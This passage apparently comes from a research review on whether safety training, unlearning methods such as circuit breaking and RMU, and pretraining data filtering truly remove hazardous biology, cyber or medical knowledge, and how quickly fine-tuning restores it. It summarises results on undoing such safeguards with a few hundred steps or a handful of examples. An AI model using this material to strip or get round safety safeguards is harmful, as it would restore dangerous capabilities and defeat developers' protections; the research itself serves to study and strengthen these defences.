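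The random removal is not a fully fair comparison, because the targeted removal deliberately spared the neurons most important for safe replies. Li and colleagues identified those neurons partly with material from one of the two test sets. A better control would spare the same neurons and remove others at random.

The origin of the surviving mechanism is also unclear. Li and colleagues note that these reasoning models did not start from safety-trained models. The tendency to refuse that the reasoning masked may therefore have come from pretraining or from the reasoning texts, rather than from earlier safety fine-tuning. The experiment still shows that a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a model has no mechanism for refusing.

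### Models that never learned the material

To see how a truly ignorant model responds to retraining, researchers need models that never acquired the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each. For some of them, they first removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8–9% of all documents. They then tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to such threats but harmless in itself.

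The answers to some of these questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without comparing the options, the filtered models performed at chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

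The filtered models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still a modest amount of training. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining.

Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the closest parallel to the experiment by Guo and colleagues, left their scores on the biology questions unchanged. Harmless training can restore what a model has stored, but it can't supply facts missing from both the weights and the new text. The rapid return of harmful answers in Llama and Qwen is therefore good evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the knowledge in place.

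Filtering seems to work for facts but less well for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, which had been pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests without precise knowledge. This is another reason not to assume that what is true of GPT-2's swear words is also true of withheld facts.

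### Disrupting the computation itself

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. Some do so by deliberately creating what the upstream view describes, a network that no longer processes the unwanted material properly. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model on harmful text until its hidden states at several layers are at right angles to those of the original model:

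h_new · h_original ≈ 0

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with training-data filtering on biology questions whose prompts included a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they could use a fact from the prompt even though they had not stored it. The models with circuit breaking did badly, which suggests that the method had disrupted their processing and not just their final choice of words.

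But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles. A safeguard can therefore act well before the output and still be easy to undo, as long as the weights keep the knowledge. That refusals disappear quickly is not evidence that they act at the output stage.

Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes hidden states for the unwanted subject towards a random vector. Researchers disagree about whether training on unrelated examples can undo it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Łucki and colleagues that training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. They concluded that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, mostly obscures knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also lists harmless training on unrelated tasks as one way unlearned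 knowledge can return. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested several variants of representation misdirection, found that a few related examples restored the knowledge fully and unrelated ones did not.

Retraining on related examples might teach the model something new instead of restoring what it had kept. *Beyond Forgetting* largely avoids this problem with one result, in which retraining on hazardous biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, and vice versa. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Newer unlearning methods may resist retraining better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had unlearned a subject equally well and found that those using its method consistently recovered less on held-out questions.

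### How the measure changes the result

The advantage of filtering looks smaller in some later tests. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained nine unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and one of the filtered models. They counted the training steps each model needed to pass 60% on held-out questions from the same biology test. In the fastest condition, the unlearned models needed about 20–66 steps and the filtered model about 126. A Llama model without unlearning needed 10.

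Resisting 126 steps of training, when the other models resisted 66 or fewer, is far less impressive than resisting 10,000. But Rosati and colleagues trained the models on other questions from the test, not on scientific text. They also used the full set of questions, including those where guessing strategies help, so a model could gain accuracy by learning how the test works. Even the Llama model that had never unlearned anything started below 50% and needed some of this training. The step counts are also hard to compare because the filtered model had a different architecture and pretraining from the Llama models.

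Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found an even quicker recovery using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They measured how well models with about a billion parameters predicted the text of medical articles. A model pretrained without the most strongly medical documents caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of such articles. Adding RMU to the filtering raised this to 150,000 tokens. Combining filtering with training against medical text throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million.

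A hundred thousand tokens is about one book's worth of text, too little to teach a model most of medicine. The filtered model more likely learned the vocabulary and style of medical articles, or drew on medical content that the filter had missed. Predicting an article's text well is a much weaker sign of knowledge than answering a specific question about it. So how durable a knowledge gap appears depends on both the subject and how knowledge is measured.

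### Refusing without the knowledge

Researchers can also use filtered models to test whether a model must be able to compute an answer before it can refuse to give it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from the pretraining data. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked everyday health questions, they gave a tenth as many correct answers as an unfiltered model.

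Rathi and Radford found that such models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though they knew less about what they were supposed to avoid. Evidently they only needed to recognize the subject of a question, and they could hardly have worked out correct answers first and then suppressed them. Llama and Qwen do store the answers, so this does not establish that they also refuse without computing them. But it means that neither a reliable refusal nor success in learning to refuse is a sign of a hidden answer.
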